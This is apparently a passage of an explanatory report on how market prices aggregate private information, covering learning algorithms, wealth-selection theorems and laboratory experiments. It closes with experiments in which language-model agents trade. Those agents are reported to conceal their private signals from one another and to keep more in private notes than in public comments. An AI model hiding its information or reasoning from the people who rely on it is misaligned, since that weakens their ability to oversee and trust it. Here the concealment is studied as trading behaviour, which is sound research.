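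1. It measures how much each pair of variables reveals about each other. In this market, a stronger correlation means that they reveal more.
2. It ranks the pairs from strongest to weakest.
3. It goes down the list and links each pair, unless the link would complete a loop.

With three variables, the method keeps the two strongest links and drops the weakest. How the trader forms her estimate depends on which link it drops.

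| Dropped link | How the trader estimates the value |
|---|---|
| Signal and price | From both, but she overlooks that the price partly reflects her signal, so she gives the signal too much weight |
| Value and price | From her signal alone |
| Value and signal | From the price alone |

When traders use the algorithm, the price cannot reveal nearly everything they know. If it did, it would be more closely correlated with the value than any one signal is. It would also be more closely correlated with each signal than the value is, because the price is partly made up of that signal. The link between value and signal would then be the weakest of the three, so the algorithm would drop it for every trader. Everybody would trade on the price alone, no signal would affect demand, and the price would reveal nothing.

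In equilibrium, otherwise identical traders use different trees. Suppose there are five groups of traders, each with its own signal, and the error in each signal has the same variance as the share's value. Pooling the five signals would explain 5/6 (83%) of the variance in the value. If the random supply of shares is small, some traders use both their signal and the price, and the rest use only the price. The price then explains (5/6)², or 69%, of the variance, according to Ellis and colleagues' formulas.

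Reducing the noise further doesn't help. If the standard deviation of supply falls to a tenth of its previous level, the fraction of traders who use their own signals also falls to a tenth, and supply distorts the price as much as before. With rational traders, the price would approach 83% as the noise disappeared. Ellis and colleagues prove that with two or more groups, some gap remains however precise their signals are.

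Adding more groups does make the price more accurate, but the gap closes more slowly than it would with rational traders.

| Groups of traders | Explained by all signals | Explained by the price |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83% | 69% |
| 20 | 95% | 91% |
| 100 | 99% | 98% |

Even so, traders can be worse off in a larger market, because more of them rely on the same price instead of their own information. If supply has a standard deviation of 0.01 and both the risk tolerance and the variance of the value are 1, about 0.4% of traders use their own signals with five groups, and only 0.1% do with a hundred. The algorithm doesn't correct this because it picks the tree that fits the data best rather than the one that earns the most. Ellis and colleagues find that traders who use only their signal can do better than those who use only the price, even when both trees fit equally well.

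A Chow-Liu tree is a poor model of machine learning in a market this simple. Because all the variables are normally distributed, an ordinary regression of the value on the price and the trader's signal would give the same forecast as Bayes' rule. Dropping links makes more sense with thousands of variables, when limited data make complicated models unreliable and no known fast method always finds the best richer tree. Ellis and colleagues note that neural networks now have trillions of parameters, but that financial markets also generate trillions of prices. They suggest, without proving it, that more complex algorithms may therefore not solve the problem.

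The argument is more likely to apply to other methods that drop variables adding little to a forecast. Once the price reveals almost everything, a trader's own signal adds little, so such a method would drop it. This is similar to the Grossman-Stiglitz paradox, except that traders here already have the information and don't use it. A method that gives even a slightly useful signal its proper weight would avoid the problem.

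## Can shifts of wealth correct prices when beliefs stay different?

Prices can become more accurate even if no trader changes her mind. When the same kind of event recurs, good forecasters win money from bad ones, and their greater wealth gives them more influence on the price. The idea that this process eventually makes prices accurate is the market selection hypothesis. Coury and Sciubba (2009), in *Belief Heterogeneity and Survival in Incomplete Markets*, call it one of the longest-standing conjectures in economics and trace it to Armen Alchian and Milton Friedman.

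### Wealth moves by Bayes' rule

Suppose Ann and Ben bet repeatedly on whether A or B will occur. The outcomes are independent, and A has the same unknown probability every time. Ann always gives A a probability of 0.60, and Ben always gives it 0.40. Both have log utility and start with 100 units of wealth, so the first price is 0.50, and Ann buys 40 securities for A from Ben. If A occurs, she wins 20 units and owns 120 of the 200. Their wealth shares are now 0.60 and 0.40, and the next price is

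0.60 × 0.60 + 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.52.

With log utility, a bet at price p multiplies a trader's wealth by π/p if A occurs and by (1 − π)/(1 − p) if B occurs, where π is her belief. If she owned a share w of all wealth before the bet, her share after A is

new share = wπ / p, with p = Σ wᵢπᵢ.

Beygelzimer and colleagues point out that this is Bayes' rule, with wealth as the prior. Suppose an outsider thinks that A's true frequency is either 60% or 40% and considers both equally likely. After seeing A once, she gives the 60% frequency a probability of 0.60 and forecasts A with a probability of 0.52, just as the market does.

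| Outcomes so far | Ann's share of wealth | Next price |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A once | 0.60 | 0.52 |
| A twice | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| A 7 times, B 3 times | 0.835 | 0.57 |
| A 60 times, B 40 times | 0.9997 | 0.60 |

After seven As and three Bs, Ann's share of wealth is 0.835, which equals the pooled posterior in the ten-trader market, because each A multiplies the ratio of her wealth to Ben's by 1.5 and each B divides it by 1.5. But the price here is only 0.57.

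The market price can match the evidence more closely when traders' beliefs are more varied. Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated 100 traders who started with equal wealth and held fixed, random beliefs between 0 and 1 about the event's probability. Over 150 bets, the price stayed very close to the event's frequency up to that point. In a run where the event occurred in 10 of the first 15 bets, traders with beliefs near 2/3 became the richest.

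Because traders' wealth reflects all their past bets, the price adjusts slowly if the world changes. After 60 As and 40 Bs, Ann is about 3,300 times as rich as Ben. If A's true frequency then dropped to 40%, the price would typically take another 100 bets to return to 0.50. Easley and colleagues show that an individual Bayesian trader has the same weakness, and propose that she never let the weight on any model get too close to zero.

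### How far can the price fall behind the best trader?

Log loss grades a forecast p by ln(1/p) if A occurs and by ln(1/(1 − p)) if B occurs, so a lower total is better. Let L be the price's total log loss over many bets and Lᵢ the total for trader i. Multiplying together the changes in her wealth gives

trader i's final share = wᵢ × e^(L − Lᵢ),

where wᵢ is her initial share. No share can exceed 1, so

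L ≤ Lᵢ + ln(1/wᵢ).

If N traders start with equal wealth, the price's total log loss therefore exceeds the best trader's by at most ln N. After seven As and three Bs, Ann's log loss is 6.32 and the price's is 6.84. The gap of 0.51 is within the limit of ln 2, or 0.69. With a thousand traders the limit is 6.9, or less than 0.001 per bet over 10,000 bets.

Beygelzimer and colleagues' bound requires no assumption about where the outcomes come from, so it holds even if an adversary picks them to make the market look bad. But it requires every trader to follow the Kelly rule, and it compares the price only with the best individual trader, so it guarantees little if all the traders are poor forecasters.

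### Which traders survive?

To state the long-run result, economists measure a belief's accuracy by its relative entropy. If A's true probability is P, the relative entropy of a belief π is

P ln(P/π) + (1 − P) ln((1 − P)/(1 − π)).

Relative entropy is the average extra log loss per bet compared with someone who knows P. It is zero only if π equals P. Suppose P is 0.50, Ben still believes 0.40, but Ann now believes 0.70. Ben's relative entropy is 0.020 and Ann's is 0.087. Ben's wealth grows relative to Ann's at an average rate equal to the difference, so after 100 bets he will typically be about 800 times as rich.

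Alvaro Sandroni proved in 2000 that a trader vanishes, meaning that her consumption falls to zero in the long run, if any other trader has a lower average relative entropy. His traders choose how much to save as well as what to bet on. Dindo and Massari (2020), in *The wisdom of the crowd in dynamic economies*, restate the theorem with these conditions:

- The market is complete.
- All traders are equally patient.
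- The economy's total resources stay between two fixed positive limits.
- Traders are risk-averse, and an extra unit becomes infinitely valuable to them as their consumption approaches zero.
- Traders agree about which states are possible, and their probabilities for those states never get arbitrarily close to zero.

Lawrence Blume and David Easley extended the result in 2006 to any Pareto-optimal allocation. Under these conditions, the result holds whichever trader is more willing to take risks, but traders must be able to choose how much they save. Coury and Sciubba describe an earlier model by Blume and Easley in which everyone saves at the same rate. In that model, the market favours traders with log utility, and a trader with correct beliefs can see her share of wealth shrink to zero because of her attitude to risk.

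Equal patience is also essential. Blume and Easley (2006), in *The Market Organism*, rank traders by

ln(discount factor) − relative entropy,

where a higher discount factor means more patience. Anyone below the top rank vanishes. Suppose A's true probability is 0.50. A trader who knows this but has a discount factor of 0.95 scores −0.051. Ben, who believes 0.40 but has a discount factor of 0.98, scores −0.041. Ben's wealth takes over because he saves more, and the price converges to 0.40 although somebody in the market knew the right answer.

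A limit on relative risk aversion can replace the condition on total resources, but Kogan, Ross and colleagues find that the hypothesis can't be extended much further.

Selection can even eliminate traders who learn the truth. *The Dynamics of Efficient Asset Trading with Heterogeneous Beliefs* (Beker and Espino, 2008) summarises a result of Blume and Easley about Bayesians who all initially consider the truth possible. Only those whose range of possibilities has the fewest dimensions survive, because they learn faster. For example, one trader might be sure that A's probability is 0.50, while another starts out considering every value from 0 to 1 equally likely. If they begin equally rich and half the outcomes are A, the second trader will be about an eighth as rich as the first after 100 bets and about an eightieth as rich after 10,000. By then she is nearly right about A's probability,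 but she never recovers what she lost while learning.

Easley and colleagues generalise this using regret, which is how much worse a trader does than the best fixed strategy in hindsight. A trader survives if and only if her regret stays within a constant of every rival's. Computer scientists usually count a learning method as successful if its regret per bet shrinks to zero, but a trader who uses such a method can still fail to survive. A Bayesian who has ruled out the truth does even worse in the long run, however small her error. If she is certain that the probability of A is 0.49 when it is really 0.50, she will eventually lose to a trader who started out considering every value. But if half the outcomes are A, that trader needs about 24,000 bets to overtake her.

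Selection is therefore slow when traders' mistakes are small. A trader who knows that the probability is 0.50 typically needs about 460 bets to become ten times as rich as a rival who believes it is 0.45. Beker and Espino describe a model by Timothy Cogley and Thomas Sargent, fitted to realistic values, in which some traders are too pessimistic about dividends. The effect of their pessimism on share prices fades slowly unless traders with correct beliefs start with much of the wealth.

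Traders can survive through luck rather than skill. In Massari (2019), *Market selection in large economies*, a continuum of traders bet against each other, and those with wrong beliefs can beat those with accurate ones. Prices still become efficient, because with so many different beliefs in the market, some are bound to fit whatever happens.

### The best trader is not the best combination

Selection moves the price towards the best trader's belief, which can be further from the truth than the starting price was. Suppose Ann believes 0.70, Ben believes 0.40, the truth is 0.50, and the two are equally rich. The price starts at 0.55, so it is off by 0.05. Ben then wins nearly all the money, and the price moves to 0.40, where it is off by 0.10. The price would be exactly right if Ben owned two-thirds of the wealth and Ann one-third, but nothing keeps their shares at those levels.

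The result is no better when traders are equally accurate. Suppose Ann believes 0.60, as she did originally, and the truth is 0.50. The first price is correct, but chance soon makes either Ann or Ben much richer. After 1,000 bets, there is a 73% chance that the price is within 0.002 of either 0.40 or 0.60, and only a 2.5% chance that it is 0.50. Blume and Easley prove that when several traders tie for the top rank, the price keeps returning close to the most extreme of their beliefs. With four or more states, the price may eventually stay away from the true probabilities, even if one of the surviving traders knows them.

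Something similar would happen if the ten-trader market ran repeatedly, with fresh signals each time and no learning from the price. All ten traders forecast equally well. Any two receive different signals in 48% of the markets, and each time this happens, the wealth of the one who is right grows by a factor of 1.5 relative to the other's. After 1,000 markets, there is a 60% chance that one of the two is more than a hundred times as rich as the other through luck alone. When one trader owns almost everything, the price reflects only that trader's signal and is close to 0.60 or 0.40. Selection would therefore make the price worse than an average of ten signals, and no closer to the pooled posterior.

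### When traders can't bet on every state

A good forecaster can take money from a bad one only if they can bet on what they disagree about. Suppose traders can trade only a bond and the earlier share, which will be worth 30 in state A, 20 in B and 10 in C. One trader knows the true probabilities, which are 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, while a second believes they are 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. Both expect the share to be worth 20 on average. If it costs 20 and neither trader has any other risk to insure, neither wants to trade it, so the second trader loses nothing despite being badly wrong about B. With an Arrow security for B, the first trader could sell to her at any price between 0.2 and 0.8 and profit on average.

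Coury and Sciubba show that this problem is general. In a complete market, only one set of beliefs is compatible with a trader's choices at the equilibrium prices. If there are fewer securities than states, many sets of beliefs are compatible with those choices, and some never converge to the truth. A trader who survives with correct beliefs would have made the same choices, and survived equally well, with some of these incorrect beliefs.

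In the example, the mistake about B doesn't affect the share's price, but other mistakes do. Coury and Sciubba also construct markets in which a trader with wrong beliefs survives even though she is less patient than a rival with correct beliefs, and prices would change if she learned the truth. In the example Blume and Easley consider their most compelling, an overly optimistic trader saves too much and eventually dominates the market. Coury and Sciubba add that Pablo Beker and Subir Chattopadhyay found incomplete markets in which traders with correct beliefs vanish.

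A repeated bet on a single yes-or-no event largely avoids this problem, because traders can bet directly on the only thing they disagree about. Share markets are more vulnerable, because investors can disagree about many events that they cannot bet on separately with the available assets.

### Traders who partly trust the price

Moving beliefs partway towards the price doesn't change the price in a single market, but over many bets it affects who wins money. Dindo and Massari assume that each trader's belief is

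(1 − α) × market consensus + α × her fixed opinion,

where α is between 0 and 1. With log utility and constant total wealth, the market consensus is simply the price, and these traders are the fractional Kelly bettors described earlier, with α as the fraction.

Suppose again that the truth is 0.50, Ben's opinion is 0.40 and Ann's is 0.70, but both now use an α of 0.2. Their beliefs depend on the price as follows.

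| Price | Ben's belief | Ann's belief | More accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 (Ben owns nearly everything) | 0.40 | 0.46 | Ann |
| 0.4875 | 0.47 | 0.53 | Equal |
| 0.70 (Ann owns nearly everything) | 0.64 | 0.70 | Ben |

If Ben gets very rich, the price approaches his opinion. This corrects Ann's optimism, so she becomes the better forecaster and starts winning money back. If she gets very rich, the opposite happens. Neither trader can take over the market, and the price fluctuates around 0.4875, which is much closer to the truth than either opinion.

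Dindo and Massari prove that the price is more accurate than every individual opinion in the long run if two conditions hold. The trader with the best opinion must give some weight to the consensus. Some other trader must also forecast better than he would if he owned all the wealth and the price therefore equalled his opinion. In the example, Ann meets the second condition if her α is below 2/3. *The Wisdom of the Crowd in Dynamic Economies* (Dindo and Massari 2019), an earlier version of the paper, covers the case where her α is 0.9. At a price of 0.40 she would believe 0.67, which is less accurate than Ben's 0.40, so she vanishes and the price converges to 0.40.

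The first condition matters because every surviving trader must be exactly as accurate as the price on average. A trader's share of wealth depends on the difference between the price's total log loss and her own. Her share shrinks to zero if her average loss is higher than the price's, and her average loss can't stay lower because her share would eventually exceed 1. If Ben ignores the price and always believes 0.40, he can survive alongside Ann, but the price will be no more accurate on average than 0.40 is. If he gives the price some weight, his belief becomes more accurate than his opinion, and the price must be as accurate as that belief.

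Traders can also make the price accurate by trusting it. Dindo and Massari prove that if traders' opinions lie on both sides of the truth, the price's average relative entropy approaches zero as those traders' α does. They must trust the price almost completely but not entirely, because if everybody adopted the price as her belief, any price would clear the market. The price improves slowly, because traders who nearly agree make only small bets. With an α of 0.001 and equal initial wealth, Ann and Ben would typically need about 8,000 bets to halve the price's initial error of 0.05.

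Giving weight to the consensus protects a trader if her own opinion is wrong. It never makes her less accurate in the long run, because if her opinion is correct, her wealth comes to dominate the market and the consensus converges to her opinion.

This process balances opposite biases, but it can't add up separate pieces of evidence, because the price stays within the range of traders' opinions.

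### Do smaller bets have the same effect?

Kets, Pennock and colleagues had earlier found the same pattern in 100,000-round simulations of betting markets, in *Betting Strategies, Market Selection, and the Wisdom of Crowds*. One trader believed the probability of an event was 0.3, another believed it was 0.8, and the true probability was 0.6. When both bet the full Kelly amount, only the second trader survived, and the price converged to 0.8. When both bet 1% of that amount, both survived, with about 40% and 60% of the wealth on average. This gives an average price of 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.6, which matches the true probability.

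Kets and colleagues conjectured, but did not prove, that the average price approaches the truth as bets get smaller. Dindo and Massari's theorem supports this for traders who bet a fraction of the Kelly amount.

Kets and colleagues got similar results from simulated traders who didn't learn from the price but were very risk-averse. Risk aversion affects who survives in these simulations but not in Sandroni's theorem, because his traders plan their savings and consumption over an infinite future, whereas the simulated traders consume nothing and consider only the next bet. Real bettors may well be closer to the simulated traders, in which case their survival also depends on how much they stake.

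Smaller bets can do worse in the short run. In another simulation by Beygelzimer and colleagues, 100 traders with varied opinions bet a fifth of the Kelly amount. After 150 bets, the price was still volatile and depended mostly on recent outcomes, whereas with full Kelly bets it had followed the overall frequency. When a trader already has nearly the right opinion, full Kelly betting shifts wealth to her faster.

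### Should traders learn how much to trust the price?

A fixed α is a rule of thumb. Traders could instead learn from experience how much weight to give the price. Dindo and Massari (2025), in *Learning Models from Prices*, compare the two approaches in a complete market where traders may all have wrong models of dividends.

If traders use Bayes' rule to update the weights on their own model and the market's, they all survive, whatever happens. The ln N argument helps to explain why. Beygelzimer and colleagues show that a trader who initially gives equal weight to her own forecasts and the market's can lose at most half her wealth. But the price then converges to the single most accurate of the traders' own models, so their opposite biases don't cancel out. In the example with opinions of 0.40 and 0.70, the price would end up at 0.40, because Ann would learn that it is a better forecast than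 her own and give her opinion less and less weight, until it no longer offset Ben's.

If the weights are fixed, some traders may vanish, but the price can become more accurate than every individual model. When it does, a trader who ignores the market vanishes. Dindo and Massari's comparison thus reverses the usual ranking of learning methods, because a fixed rule can produce a better price than Bayes' rule, even though Bayes' rule protects each trader better.

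Bayes' rule selects the best single model, even when a mixture of models would predict better. *On the survival of agents that under-react to information* (Massari, 2020) finds that a trader who reacts to evidence less than Bayes' rule requires never loses all her wealth to a Bayesian with the same information, and can drive the Bayesian out of the market when all the available models are wrong. If one of the models is correct, no mixture can predict better than it does, so keeping fixed weights on several models no longer gives an advantage.

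## What do laboratory markets with people and AI agents show?

The theories so far predict anything from an average of private beliefs to the full pooled posterior, depending on what traders know and how they reason. Researchers can rarely use prices from real markets to decide between these predictions, because nobody knows what evidence each trader had. In a laboratory market, the experimenter hands out the signals, so she can calculate both the pooled posterior and the price that would form if traders didn't learn from each other, then check which is closer to the actual price.

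### One security or a full set

*Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information in Laboratory Security Markets* (Plott and Sunder, 1988) set the pattern for later work. In each trading period, the state was x, y or z. If it was x, half the traders learned that it was not y, and the other half learned that it was not z. No trader could identify the state alone, but two with different clues could have done so by sharing them. The traders, mostly students, worked in groups of eight or twelve and called out offers to buy and sell. At the end of the period, each security paid a dividend that depended on the state.

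Plott and Sunder compared three arrangements:

- one security that paid different dividends to different traders
- a full set of three Arrow securities, which also paid different dividends to different traders
- one security that paid the same dividend to everyone.

A fully revealing equilibrium exists in all three cases, so rational expectations theory predicts that all three should work equally well. The Arrow securities and the identical dividends worked, but the single security with different dividends did not. One of the failed markets had two types of trader, with these dividends and predicted prices:

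| | State x | State y | State z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dividend to type I | 70 | 160 | 300 |
| Dividend to type II | 230 | 90 | 60 |
| Price if everyone knows the state | 230 | 160 | 300 |
| Price if traders use only their own clue | 199 | 257 | 257 |

Competing buyers should bid the price up to the most the security is worth to anyone. If everyone knows the state, that price is the higher of the two dividends. If traders use only their own clues, it is the highest average dividend any of them expects.

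The three fully revealing prices are different, so a trader who knew which price went with each state could infer the state. But traders didn't know each other's dividends, so if the security sold for 200, they couldn't tell whether the buyers had good news or received larger dividends. In Plott and Sunder's 1983 working paper, final prices in seven of the eight markets of this kind were closer to those based on private clues than to the fully revealing ones. In one market, prices drifted upwards and were about the same whatever the state.

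Arrow securities remove much of this ambiguity. In state x, half the traders know that the security for y is worthless. It would pay every type of trader something if y occurred, so different dividends can't explain why people sell it for almost nothing. The sellers must know that y is impossible. Two groups traded Arrow securities for nine periods and then switched to a single security. Their prices were closer to the full-revelation prediction before the switch and to the private-clue prediction after it.

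Identical dividends help for a similar reason. When the security pays every trader the same amount, only information can make one trader value it more than another. In one such market, the security paid 50, 240 or 490, depending on the state. The traders had been in laboratory markets before, and none could tell the state from their own clue. In the last five periods, average prices were 240, 240, 50, 489 and 489, within 1 of the correct value each time.

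So even when a revealing equilibrium exists, traders need to know how information affects prices, and they can't know this if they don't know why other people are buying.

The successes may be less reliable than they look. Corgnet, Deck and colleagues repeated the experiment in *When Do Security Markets Aggregate Dispersed Information?* and failed to replicate them. They conclude that, under the original conditions, rational expectations are very unlikely to describe prices better than private clues alone. However, they found robust aggregation with a new design that combined features of the original ones. An earlier version of the paper, *Reconsidering Rational Expectations and the Aggregation of Diverse Information* (2020), describes this design as consistent with the structure of actual prediction markets. Corgnet and colleagues call aggregation "fragile", which seems fair because the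 result depends so much on the market's details.

### Learning from trades that don't happen

Plott and Sunder's clues are fairly easy to combine, because the true state is the only one that no trader can rule out. Choo, Kaplan and Zultan (2017), in *Information aggregation in Arrow–Debreu markets*, set a harder problem. They divided twelve people into three groups of four and randomly labelled each group X or O. Everyone could see the other two groups' labels but not their own group's. There were four Arrow securities, one for each possible number of X groups (0, 1, 2 or 3), and each paid 100 to any holder if its number was correct.

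Suppose all three groups are X. Every trader sees two Xs and considers 2 and 3 equally likely, so without learning, the securities for 2 and 3 would each cost 50. Nobody's orders reveal anything new, because everyone has the same beliefs about the securities. But traders can still learn from the price of the security for 1. If only two groups were X, their members would each see one X and one O, so they would think the number might be 1 and be willing to pay for that security. If its price stays near 0, there must be three X groups.

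Seven sets of twelve people played ten rounds each. By the end of trading, the correct security had the highest price in 23 of the 35 markets in the first five rounds and 29 of 35 in the last five. Experience seems to help, as expected if people have to learn what prices mean.

Checking only that the correct security has the highest price is a loose test, since a price of 51 against 49 would pass. In the last five rounds, the correct security cost at least twice as much as any other in about half of the markets. Choo and colleagues also compared final prices with the two theoretical predictions, using a measure on which prices without learning would score −25 and fully revealing prices would score 25. The average score rose from −3 in the first five rounds to 5 in the last five. A score of 5 is about 60% of the way from the price without learning to the fully revealing one, so even experienced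 traders left much of the information out of the price.

Inexperienced traders also made simpler mistakes. In the first five rounds, 19% of purchases were at prices above 100, the most a security could pay. Some buyers may have hoped to resell at a higher price or mislead others. The final prices of the four securities added up to 216 on average, although exactly one would pay 100. In the last five rounds, the average sum was 119.

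After each market closed, the traders guessed the number of X groups. In the first five rounds, 51% were right, about the same as if they had picked at random between the two numbers they considered possible at the start. In the last five, 71% were right. Someone who named the security with the highest final price would have been right 83% of the time, which means many traders failed to use information on their screens.

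Prices can be more accurate than most of the people who trade at them. Twenty of the 84 participants guessed correctly in at least nine of their ten rounds. These experts earned about 750 units a round, compared with about 550 for the others, and a larger share of their purchases was of the winning security. There is only weak direct evidence that the experts pushed prices to the right level. About 65% of their purchases left the price at least as close to its fully revealing level as the previous trade had, compared with 61% for everyone else, a difference that was not statistically significant.

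Choo and colleagues found no significant difference in prices between markets where all traders began with the same beliefs and markets where they didn't. But traders began with the same beliefs in only 17 of the 70 markets, too few to rule out a moderate difference. In the first five rounds of those markets, only 39% of guesses were correct, which means many people did worse than random guessing would have. They may have relied too much on the fact that one or two X groups are more common overall than none or three, even though their own observations had already made that fact irrelevant.

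### How much private information reaches the price?

Page and Siemroth (2021), in *How Much Information Is Incorporated into Financial Asset Prices?*, analyzed experiments in which researchers knew precisely what information traders had. They used 664 markets from five studies, according to Galanis. They estimated that prices reflected almost all public information but less than half of private information.

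A price can therefore contain much private information and still be a poor estimate of the pooled posterior. In the ten-trader market, for example, the price moved to 0.69, only half as far as it should have in log odds. Page and Siemroth's measure may not be the same as this log-odds fraction.

This result could come from cursed traders, who misread the price, or from traders who distrust each other's signals, as in the model of Kyle and colleagues. The estimate alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

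Adding public information can make this worse. Ruiz-Buforna, Camacho-Cuena and colleagues (2020), in *Overweighting of public information in financial markets*, released a public signal in a laboratory market where traders could also acquire information. Traders acquired less information, and prices became less informative, mainly because the public signal had too much weight in them. The researchers attribute this to strategic concerns about pricing. This resembles Keynes's newspaper contest, because a signal that everyone has seen is a good guide to what others will pay, even if it predicts the payoff poorly.

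How well a market aggregates information also depends on the form of the asset's payoff. Anderson reports an experiment with Bossaerts and Felix Fattinger that compared two assets. One paid the average of the traders' signals, and the other paid all or nothing depending on which signal the majority held. The market aggregated information well for the first asset but less efficiently for the second. When the signals are almost evenly split, changing one signal barely moves the average but can switch the second payoff from nothing to the full amount. A small mistake about what others know can therefore cause a large error in the second asset's price.

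In theory, if traders are honest and reason perfectly, the price of a majority contract aggregates their signals, because the contract's payoff is a weighted threshold function of those signals. Anderson's result suggests that actual traders also need some room for error, and winner-take-all contracts allow less.

### Can information cross between separate markets?

In all these experiments, everyone traded in the same market. In *Intermediaries and Information Aggregation in Fragmented Markets*, Choo, Kaplan and Zhou (2025) split Plott and Sunder's clues between two markets. Each market had three Arrow securities, each of which paid 20 if its state occurred. Each also had four informed traders, who could see and trade only in that market. If the state was y, the informed traders in one market knew that it wasn't x and those in the other knew that it wasn't z, so neither market contained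 enough information to identify the state.

A group of intermediaries could trade in both markets but received no clue. If they noticed that informed traders on the left didn't want the security for x and those on the right didn't want the one for z, they could infer that the state was y. They could then pass this information to everyone else by buying the security for y in both markets.

Some groups had six intermediaries and others had two. From the start, closing prices in the groups with six were closer to full revelation than to the prediction without learning. In the groups with two, this was true only in the second half of the experiment, from round 7 onwards. By then, the two kinds of group did not differ significantly in how close prices came to full revelation or how quickly they got there.

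The traders' guesses show that people learned too. In the second half, 84% of the informed traders in groups with two intermediaries identified the state, compared with the 50% expected if they had learned nothing from trading. Among the intermediaries, 95% identified it, compared with an expected 33%.

More surprisingly, the two intermediaries earned more than the informed traders, although they started with no information about the state. With six intermediaries, competition reduced their profits to about those of the informed traders. Someone who can compare two markets may therefore gain more from a private signal than the person who received it. This helps explain why people connect separate markets, but it also weakens the incentive to collect information.

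When there were only two intermediaries, informed traders also seemed to learn from signals other than transaction prices, such as unfilled offers. Many rational expectations models leave out such signals. This supports Anderson's suggestion that traders can learn from more than the price.

### Markets of AI agents

Galanis tested whether AI agents can make the same kinds of inference. The agents were language models that were given private signals and the trading history, and chose what to buy or sell. Three agents took turns trading in a market that used a logarithmic market scoring rule. Each of the three signals was equally likely to be Yes or No. Galanis told the agents how far various trades would move the price, so they didn't have to calculate this.

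He varied the difficulty by changing what each agent knew and when the security paid. All four securities were separable, so in theory their prices converge to the correct value in every equilibrium. The last column shows the prices after each of the first three moves if all three agents reason correctly and report honestly.

| Structure | Each agent knows | Security pays 1 if | Actual signals | Correct prices |
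|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Its own signal | At least two are Yes | Yes, Yes, Yes | 0.75, 1, 1 |
| Medium | Its own signal | All three are Yes | Yes, Yes, No | 0.25, 0.50, 0 |
| Hard | Its own signal | All three are Yes | Yes, Yes, Yes | 0.25, 0.50, 1 |
| Very hard | The other two signals | Exactly two are Yes | Yes, Yes, Yes | 0.50, 0.50, 0 |

The very hard structure is based on a well-known puzzle in which people have to work out the colour of their own hat from what others say about theirs. The solution takes three steps:

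1. The first agent sees two Yeses. The security pays only if its own signal is No, so it sets the price at 0.50. If it had seen two Nos, it would have known that the security was worthless and set the price at 0. Everyone can therefore infer that the second and third signals aren't both No.
2. The second agent also sees two Yeses and leaves the price at 0.50. If the third signal had been No, the second agent would have known from the first step that its own was Yes. It would then have known all three signals and moved the price to 0 or 1. Since it didn't, the third signal must be Yes.
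3. The third agent sees that the other two signals are Yes and has now learned its own. All three are Yes, so the security is worthless, and it moves the price to 0.

The price doesn't change in the second step, which is itself informative, as it was in the experiment with X and O groups. The models could describe the puzzle fairly accurately when Galanis asked them about it separately, but judging by their comments while trading, none of them recognised it in the market.

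Galanis ran 1,772 markets in January 2026 with eight models, which he combined into twelve teams. He ran another 576 in April with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table shows the median probability that the January markets assigned to the correct outcome. It also shows how often the final price was within 0.1 of the correct value, for the four most capable January teams and the April teams.

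| Structure | Median probability, all January teams | Close to correct, best January teams | Close to correct, April teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Almost 1 | 66% | 81% |
| Medium | Almost 1 | 87% | 100% |
| Hard | 0.73 | 44% | 51% |
| Very hard | 0.50 | 22% | 17% |

The perfect score in the medium structure is weak evidence that agents learn from one another. The third agent always moves last, and it knows from its own No that the security is worthless. The easy structure tests inference better, because the second agent has to work out the first agent's signal from the price. Even the April teams failed to get close to the correct price in about a fifth of those markets.

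The January medians also don't reflect some very large errors. The average squared error across all January markets was 0.266 at the end of trading, hardly better than the 0.274 of the opening prices, which contained no information. In April, trading reduced it from 0.277 to 0.149. The agents in the January markets lost £46 each on average, whereas they would have earned £25 each if the final prices had been correct. Under a market scoring rule, traders as a group lose money only if the final price scores worse than the opening price.

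More capable January teams made smaller errors on average, mainly because they avoided extreme mistakes. Their median market was not significantly better. An agent earned more if it was more capable, and less if the agents in its market were more capable on average.

In the very hard structure, the April teams did not find the right answer more often, but they were less confident when they failed. The share of markets that ended within 0.1 of the wrong extreme fell from 30% for all January teams to 10% for the April teams. The share that ended within 0.1 of 0.50 rose from 38% to 66%. A price near 0.50 is less likely to mislead an outsider, but she learns nothing from it that she didn't know before trading began. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have all released stronger models since April, so these results don't show what the best AI agents can do now.

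### Why more time and more talk didn't help

Galanis also let some agents post public comments, varied the number of rounds from three to nine, and told some agents to maximise their profits over the whole market instead of only the current round. None of these changes had a significant effect on accuracy. The theory of separable securities predicts this, but it also predicts that the markets will succeed. Many of them failed, so the results support the theory only weakly. The evidence of no effect is stronger for comments and the number of rounds than for the strategic instructions, where the experiment could have missed a small effect.

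The agents could have solved the problem immediately if they had all stated their signals truthfully in the comments. Instead, they wrote about 84 words in their private notes and only 40 in public, and they concealed more in the harder structures.

The timing of this behavior suggests that the agents were reacting to the three possible market lengths in their instructions rather than planning ahead to protect valuable information. They were more truthful in rounds 3, 6 and 9, even when the market had nine rounds and the agent trading in round 6 would trade again. The third agent always traded in those rounds, so its position could also explain the pattern. But it wouldn't explain why the other two didn't reveal significantly more in rounds 7 and 8 of nine-round markets, when they traded for the last time and revealing their signals could no longer reduce their profits.

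Galanis ran a further 1,728 markets in which he gave agents a summary of what had generally worked and what hadn't in the earlier ones. This didn't improve accuracy either, and the agents concealed more from each other. Showing agents the outcome of each round might work better, since people in the X and O experiment saw these outcomes and could learn from their own mistakes.

### Do people reason more deeply than AI agents?

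Galanis argues that the AI agents reach a limit close to the one experiments have found in people, who rarely reason more than two steps ahead about each other. He cites Terri Kneeland's 2015 estimate that 93% of people act rationally but only 44% are "third-order" rational, meaning they also believe that others are rational and that others believe the same. The third agent in the very hard structure needs roughly this kind of reasoning, because it has to trust that the second agent would have solved the problem if the third signal had been No, which requires the second agent to have trusted the first.

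A price near 0.50 could therefore be a sensible response to unreliable partners. Suppose the third agent believes that the second would have found the answer with probability q if the third signal had been No. When the second agent leaves the price at 0.50, the probability that the security pays is

(1 − q) / (2 − q).

If q is 1, the correct price is 0 and the third agent should be certain. If q is 1/3, the correct price is 0.40, and for any lower q it is between 0.40 and 0.50, so an agent that sets a price in that range isn't necessarily reasoning badly. But a low q probably doesn't explain all the failures. The April teams got close to the correct price in 81% of the easy markets, which require a somewhat simpler inference. If q were also 0.81, the correct price would be about 0.16.

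The theory that predicts success here assumes an equilibrium, in which each trader knows how the others will behave. This assumption fails if agents can't work out what another agent's move means, or if they can but don't trust that agent. The final prices don't show which of these happened.

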